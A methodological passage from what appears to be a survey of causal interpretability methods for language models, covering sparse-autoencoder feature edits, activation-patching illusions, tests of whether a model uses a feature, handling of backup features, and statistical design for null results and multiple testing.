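Consistent directions were rare in Gemma-2-2B. Among features associated with copying, rule-following and translation, 3 of 239 had one. Among features associated with a city's country, where one might expect a stable effect, 25 of 10,632 did in three SAEs combined. Between 14 and 36 per cent of the country features, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Most of the others fitted none of the method's patterns. The exact counts depend on the thresholds for each pattern, but they make it risky to infer what a feature does from one prompt or from the average over many.

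### Predicting an edit from correlations

A linear probe is a straight line fitted to a readout, such as the log-probability of an answer, against a feature's strength. If the log-probability is 1 higher whenever the feature's strength is 1 higher, the probe predicts that adding 1 to the feature will raise the log-probability by 1. Guo and colleagues worked out exactly why this prediction can be wrong.

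In their simplest example, the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the readout is the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but adding 1 to that coordinate alone doesn't change the readout. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this discrepancy, because a model that reads the first coordinate and one that reads the second give identical outputs on every natural input. Their outputs differ only when an intervention makes the coordinates unequal.

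The general result compares the probe's prediction with the average first-order effect of the edit, which is the edit times the gradient:

prediction − first-order effect = S + O − C

In the example, the omitted-variable term, O, accounts for the whole gap. The probe's slope includes the contribution of everything that normally varies with the feature, while the edit changes only the feature. The same kind of gap can arise when a concept is split across several SAE features, or when the edit changes token positions that the probe doesn't read.

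C is the covariance between edit and gradient, and it matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies between prompts. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on a prompt where the readout's slope is 1, and strength 0 on another where the slope is −1. Ablation changes the readout by −2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, an average of −1. But the average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0, so their product would wrongly predict no change. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so C is zero.

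The remaining term, S, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual, comes from curvature. On the switch-like curve used earlier to illustrate stability, a line fitted through the points at z = 0 and z = 2 has a slope of 0.5, but the gradient at both points is almost zero. The probe predicts the effect of a large edit better than the gradient does here, because going from 2 to 0 lowers the readout by nearly 1, as the line predicts. A gap between the probe's slope and the gradient therefore doesn't always mean that the probe is wrong.

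For the small steering edits that Guo and colleagues tested, the probe nearly always overstated the effect. Across four models, the median first-order effect was 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe implied. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below chance partly because it often predicted zero, which counted as wrong. It did so because it read only the final token position, where many of the features were never active. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided that problem but still exaggerated the effects overall.

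### Patching through a dormant pathway

An edit can produce exactly the expected effect and still not show how the model works. In the three-unit network, take the inputs 1 and 5, with hidden activations h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher wants to find where the network stores the input, and tries patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

h → h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

1. The difference h′ − h is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with v is 4/√2. All of this comes from the first unit, because the second is 0 on both inputs.
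2. Multiplying by v spreads the change equally over the first two units, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0).
3. The edited activation is (3, 2, 1). The output ignores the first unit and doubles the second, which gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This is the output for an input of 5, so v looks like the place where the network stores its input. But the third unit, which actually carries the input, still has its old value. The patch measured a difference in a unit disconnected from the output and wrote it into a dormant unit, which can change the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching either of these two units alone would have had no effect.

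Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in real models. They studied GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names, using distributed alignment search, which learns a direction along which patching changes the output in the desired way. They searched for a direction encoding which name came first, once inside the multilayer perceptron of layer 8 and once in the full activation after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average after patching.

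| Patch | Inside the perceptron | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that site | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Inside the perceptron, the learned direction has a large effect although replacing the whole layer has slightly the opposite effect, and most of the effect goes away without the disconnected part. At least three quarters of the dimensions there are disconnected, because the layer's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768. A learned direction had an even stronger effect when Makelov and colleagues gave the layer random weights, so such a direction doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about names. In the activation after the layer, the learned direction passes the same checks. ("Connected" there means readable by the three main heads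 that copy the name.)

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. They argue that natural activations often vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

They apply the test to the third unit of the small network. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer. But if the researcher first rescales the vector to length one, which is how Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction, the output is 5. The misleading direction v then passes too, because the connected part of either direction lies along (0, 2, 1), so the test doesn't distinguish between them in this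 network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

Wu and colleagues also note that the 46.7 per cent effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the log-odds this far matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. That seems reasonable, given an average logit difference of about 3.5. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on recalled facts, because each direction was derived from a single pair of facts and may have fitted only that pair. Geiger, one of Wu's co-authors, later co-authored the 2024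 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway without an unusually large edit, because the change along v is never longer than the full difference h′ − h. It also notes that the validated direction in the table scores higher than the full patch (140.7 versus 123.6 per cent), so exceeding the full patch isn't proof of an illusion. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes choosing subspaces that are as statistically independent as possible, instead of searching for large effects. In the small network, the first and third units always match, so putting them in separate subspaces would score badly.

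### Installing and removing natural values

Steering results raise a related doubt, because large edits can push a feature far outside its usual range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined two published SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, one more active for things the model knows about and the other for things it doesn't. Steering with the second, using the published method, raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent.

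They then set the feature's strength at a single token. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. The much higher value reached in the published steering raised it by 12 points. The remaining difference from steering is probably due to the number of tokens edited. Setting a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the tests can detect effects at natural values.

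To measure use, Che and Li paired inputs that show a behaviour with similar inputs that don't, and ran three tests:

- installation copies the feature's value from the input with the behaviour into the one without it;
- removal copies the value the other way;
- rescue changes the model upstream so that the behaviour weakens, then restores the feature's natural value further on.

The installation and removal scores are fractions of the natural difference in behaviour between the two inputs. The rescue score is the fraction of the upstream damage repaired by restoring the feature. Che and Li treat the installation score as evidence that the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, and the larger of the removal and rescue scores as a measure of how strongly the model uses it. Besides the SAE features, they tested directions fitted to the average difference between known and unknown things, and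 a set of 147 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement.

| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| SAE feature for unknown things, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
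| SAE feature for known things, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The agreement features do well on all three tests. None of the four effects measured for the single SAE features is clearly different from zero, but the study used only 148 pairs and had no rescue test, so the model may still use these features somewhat. A separate test of the feature for known things gives clearer evidence. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used something's common name instead of a rare one. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

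Removing the direction in Gemma has a strong effect and installing it has a weak one, so it behaves like one input of an AND gate. Llama's direction shows the reverse pattern and behaves like one input of an OR gate. But if the OR gate fully explained Llama's results, restoring the direction should have repaired most of the upstream damage, not a quarter of it. Che and Li suggest that later components may be compensating for the edits.

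The scores also depend on how the researcher writes the values into the model. An alternative method matched the requested strengths of the agreement features more exactly when the SAE re-encoded the activation, but it lowered the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56. The two methods change the activation differently, and later layers take that activation as input.

### Evidence that the model uses a feature

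An effect shows that the later layers respond to a particular edit on the prompts tested. If the edit uses natural values, and both installation and removal work, the result is much less likely to be an artefact of an overly strong edit. But the misleading direction v in the three-unit network would pass all three of Che and Li's tests perfectly. Installation turns an output of 1 into 5, removal turns 5 into 1, and if the input drops from 5 to 1, restoring the old value along v brings the output back to 5. Che and Li acknowledge the general limit. They edited the activation that passes between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely.

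v has no normal route from input to output, because the part of it that the output reads is zero on every input. To support a claim that the model uses a feature, a researcher therefore needs to show that the part of the feature that later layers read varies on ordinary text, and to identify what writes that part and what reads it.

Makelov and colleagues did this for their validated direction in GPT-2. The direction separated prompts by the order of the names, and the heads already known to send information about that order wrote to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention was most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They could make these checks because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already mapped the circuit, which nobody has done for most SAE features.

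## How a study can test the three assumptions

Lin and Liu audited 30 papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed such a section, which would normally be in the main text. A smaller audit of the main texts of ten papers also found no such section, though six papers discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose papers to cover the main methods, not at random, so neither audit shows how common such sections are in the field.

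They also counted how many of 30 papers offered a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions it needs. The count was 19 under a strict coding rule and 26 under a permissive one. A successful steering experiment, for example, shows that a direction has an effect, but does not show whether the SAE has divided the activation into the units the model uses.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions with reasons for believing them. For each core assumption, it should offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumption fails. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate. A vague statement like "We assume sufficiency" would be boilerplate because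 it tells a reader little. A more useful section would include a statement that someone could show to be wrong, such as "We assume that no other feature in this layer can replace feature 412, and we test this by removing it together with the five features most often active beside it."

### What each kind of evidence supports

How much a study has to assume depends on what it claims. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels of causal question, with refusal as the example:

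- Observation: if activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there.
- Intervention: if editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that such edits affect refusal on the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt on which the model complied, the claim is that a certain edit would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

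Researchers can check some counterfactual claims, although Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network's output is deterministic once the input and the edit are fixed, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit and see what happens. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. "Without this feature, the model would not have refused" may be true if later backup components keep their original values and false if they can respond to the edit. Researchers can run both versions, but they have to state which one their claim refers to.

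In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent used wording that could imply a stronger claim than the method supported. A language model did the main coding under human oversight. The coding treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from". When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or a phrase like "the circuit", the figure fell to 47 per cent. The study measured wording, so it does not show how many of the findings are wrong.

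### Separating the edit from the SAE's error

All three tests need a baseline that accounts for the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose a study measures the margin between the right answer's logit and a wrong answer's. The margin is 2.0 in the untouched model, 1.6 when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and 1.5 when it runs on the reconstruction with one feature set to zero. Comparing 1.5 with 2.0 would attribute an effect of 0.5 to the feature, but 0.4 of that comes from reconstruction error.

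One solution is to keep the error term in the edited run, as the edits defined earlier do. Both runs then contain the same error, so the error alone can't explain the difference between them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes this solution. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) instead used a run with the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, which gives an effect of 0.1 in the example.

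The two methods can give different results, because the second measures the edit's effect around the reconstruction ĥ, where the later layers may respond differently than they do around h. For claims about the original model, keeping the error is the better choice. It also makes the code easy to check. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) edits features of vision models in this way, multiplying a feature's strength by a factor γ. Setting γ = 1 returns the original activation, so if the output then changes by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

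### Re-encoding and untargeted concepts

A researcher can test modularity by running the SAE's encoder on h and on the edited activation, then comparing the strengths of the unedited features. If the study uses reconstructions, the baseline should be the encoding of the reconstruction ĥ, which generally differs from the original z.

Averaging over all features can hide changes in a few of them. If ten features in a dictionary of 65,536 each change by 1 and the rest don't change, the mean change is about 0.00015. The largest changes and the number of features that switched on or off are more informative.

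The encoder may respond to overlaps that don't affect later layers, or fail to respond to ones that do. The second half of the test therefore measures a list of concepts, chosen in advance, that the edit shouldn't affect. The selectivity scores that Mueller and colleagues used are one way to do this.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a simpler version for SAEs trained on two Pythia models. The experiment labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. It then removed the feature and compared the rise in prediction loss where that token came next (ΔL_C) with the rise elsewhere (ΔL_other):

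S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Of 405 strongly labelled features, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features matched for activity. The experiment used separate texts for training the SAEs, labelling the features and testing them, so a label that fitted one set of texts by luck had no advantage in the test.

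The low pass rate among controls shows that the test can tell features apart. But a feature can pass while doing considerable damage elsewhere, as long as it does more damage to its own token. Someone testing modularity should therefore report ΔL_other as well as the difference.

Measuring side effects for every feature in a dictionary takes a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) proposes forecasting them from statistics that can be collected without editing any features, such as decoder geometry and how often features are active together. These forecasts could help researchers decide which features to test first.

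### Sweeping the coefficient in both directions

To test stability, a researcher edits the feature at several sizes, upwards and downwards, and looks for the steepest response. Here is an invented sweep:

| Size of edit, δ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Dividing each change from 2.0 by the size of the edit gives at most 0.1 for edits up to 1, and at most 0.2 downwards and 0.75 upwards for edits up to 2. A study that only reduced the feature would have missed the steep response to increasing it. These ratios are lower limits on L, because the response could be steeper between the tested points. The next step would be to test more edit sizes between 1 and 2. If the feature's natural strength is 1, the edit of −2 takes it to −1, a value the encoder never produces.

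Guo and colleagues combined small steps in the two directions into a single slope, [g(δ) − g(−δ)]/2δ, and compared it with the gradient. This works well for small steps, but at δ = 2 in the table it gives 0.475, which is not the slope in either direction. For larger edits, it is better to report the two directions separately.

Step sizes also need a natural scale. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested steps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a feature's typical strength when active, using a separate set of sentences. They chose the smallest step that moved a classifier's probability by at least 0.02 on average while leaving fewer than a quarter of its outputs close to 0 or 1. This is a sensible way to find a usable edit, but it doesn't measure L.

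Random directions of the same length show how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size moves the readout. They are a weak control on their own, since feature directions did more damage than random ones in the steering-grid experiments. Other active features, scaled to the same length, are a stricter control.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used randomly chosen active features as controls for features that predicted wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. They set each feature to zero or to a mean value, or raised it by 1, 2 or 4 standard deviations. When they applied these edits to the question or the answer options, the error-predicting features moved the answer margin more than the controls did and corrected more wrong answers, although corrections were rare. But the direction of the effect was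 inconsistent across editing methods, prompt templates and answer orders. Results that look regular across edit strengths on one template can therefore be a poor guide to results on another.

Some of the disagreement between editing methods may come from how the researchers defined the mean. They averaged each feature's highest strength on each prompt, then inserted that average at every token in the edited span. This strengthened the feature wherever it had been weak or inactive, so "mean replacement" could act more like steering than removal.

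### Removing suspected backups together

Suppose a margin is 2.0 in the intact model, 1.9 without feature A, 1.9 without feature B and 0.6 without both. A study that counts only effects of at least 0.2 would discard both features. Yet removing them together costs 1.4, seven times the sum of the separate losses. Their interaction is

2.0 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0.6 = −1.2

which is the sign of an OR gate. With B already gone, removing A costs 1.3.

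Before concluding that A and B back each other up, the researcher has to rule out the size of the joint edit as an explanation. If each feature contributes a vector of length 3 and the two are perpendicular, the joint edit has length √18, or about 4.2. An edit that large might move the activation out of a region where small changes barely affect the margin. As controls, the researcher can remove unrelated pairs of features with the same joint length, and separately subtract 4.2 units along A alone. If the margin stays near 1.9 in both controls, backup is the better explanation.

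A second check is to compare ablation with steering. The ablation should use prompts where the feature is active, and the steering should use prompts where both the feature and its suspected backup are inactive. Steering should set the feature to a strength it reaches naturally. In the example, switching on A when both are inactive raises the margin from 0.6 to 1.9.

| Removing it where active | Switching it on where absent | Likely explanations |
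|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | It acts largely by itself |
| Effect | No effect | It needs a partner, like an AND input |
| No effect | Effect | It has a backup, or steering has opened a normally dormant route |
| No effect | No effect | The model doesn't use it, its effects cancel, or the edits are too small |

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small usually chose the wrong name when the object changing hands was "the keys". An SAE feature for cryptographic keys was strongly active on those prompts, but removing it didn't change the outcome. The paper suggests that several features active together may share the causal role. Removing them all at once would test that. So far, the null result is equally compatible with the feature playing no part. The feature's top ranking was also fragile, since other random seeds put different features first.

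### What joint edits cost

Testing every pair among sixteen features takes 137 runs per prompt (one intact, 16 with a single feature ablated and 120 with a pair ablated). These runs measure each interaction only with the other 14 features present. Measuring the interactions under every combination of the other features would take all 65,536 subsets. Fitting a pairwise model, which also has 137 coefficients, takes only a few hundred sampled subsets. The study that introduced the additivity residual used 384 per prompt. The times below assume 100 prompts and a computer that completes 50 runs a second.

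| Design | Runs per prompt | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, singles and pairs | 137 | 5 minutes |
| Sampled subsets | 384 | 13 minutes |
| Every subset | 65,536 | 36 hours |

Sampling therefore takes little time for a short list. Finding the list takes longer, because 1,000 candidate features form 499,500 pairs, and testing them all at the same speed would take more than 11 days. Looking for the backups of one known feature is much faster. Co-ablation needs two runs for each of the other 999 features, with and without the known one, or about 2,000 runs per prompt, which take just over an hour.

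### How many prompts a null result needs

Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on 100 prompts and finds a mean effect of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the 95 per cent interval is

0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.05

or about −0.08 to 0.12. If the study counts an effect of 0.1 as important, it can't exclude one. The number of prompts needed for a half-width of 0.03 is

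n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,070

If the mean stayed at 0.02, the interval would then run from −0.01 to 0.05 and exclude 0.1.

That would settle the average effect, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is itself evidence of an effect. Removing the feature moves the margin by about 0.5 on a typical prompt, up on some and down on others, and this isn't measurement noise because the network is deterministic. Removing matched control features would show whether that is unusual for an edit of the same size, and sorting the prompts by the sign of the effect might show what the feature does.

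The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 1,070 prompts come from ten templates, with 107 prompts each, and effects within a template have a correlation of only 0.05, the prompts carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Adding new templates would help more than adding names to the existing ones.

### Stopping early and testing many features

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. A researcher who instead checks after every 100 prompts and stops once the interval excludes zero has many chances to get a false positive. Asiaee solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true mean at every sample size at once, so the researcher can stop at any point.

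The simplest version is expensive. For a score between 0 and 1, an interval that makes no further assumption about the distribution has a half-width of 0.030 after 2,000 samples if the researcher looks only once. Allowing a look after every sample widens it to 0.070. A better version imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value m of the mean, with capital

K_n(m) = Π_t (1 + λ_t(B_t − m))

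where B_t is the score on trial t and λ_t is a bet chosen from earlier trials. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5 per cent. The interval keeps every m against which the gambler hasn't yet won that much. When scores vary little, wrong values of m drop out quickly. Asiaee used both versions to show that patching a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90 per cent of a behaviour. The simple one needed 1,875 samples and the betting one 102.

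Asiaee's recovery score sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which makes it unsuitable for null results. If a patch has effects of 0.1 and −0.1 equally often, the true average is 0, but the average after clipping is 0.05. A change in probability avoids this problem because it always lies between −1 and 1, so the researcher can rescale it without losing its sign.

Testing many features creates another problem. Among 1,000 features with no effect, tests at the 5 per cent level will flag about 50. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 paper by Khera, combines sequential testing with a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false positives. Each feature gets an e-value, a running measure of evidence from paired runs with and without the feature. If the feature has no effect, the expected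 e-value is at most 1. With K candidates and a target rate α, the selection rule, called e-BH, reports the largest group of k features whose e-values are all at least

K / (αk)

The guarantee holds however the features depend on one another, which is important when they overlap and share prompts.

Khera tested 89 candidates on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small and recovered six at α = 0.05. By the formula, each needed an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fitted the task.

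On the same data, a method called Model-X knockoffs recovered none. It compares each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes this method for controlling false discoveries among SAE features. Knockoffs test whether a feature's observed activity is associated with the outcome, whereas Khera's method tests the effects of ablation. The version Khera ran also assumed that feature strengths are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for features that are zero on most inputs.

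The error control applies only to the six features the test reported, so the other 83 may still matter. In Khera's synthetic tests, the method recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects, so it can miss weak ones. A feature with a perfect backup would show no ablation effect at any sample size. Before discarding a feature, a researcher needs to ablate it together with its likely backups and to have an interval narrow enough to exclude important effects.

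### What more runs cannot settle

Asiaee distinguishes between estimating a quantity reliably and choosing a quantity that captures the causal structure of interest. Using more prompts helps only with the first. It can't show, for instance, that the SAE's features are the right units. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from two such SAEs could pass every test here while dividing the activation differently.

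A modularity test covers only the side effects that researchers choose to measure, and a joint ablation can reveal only the backups they choose to include. Even a feature that passes all these tests may affect the output through a normally dormant route, as the misleading patch in the three-unit network did.
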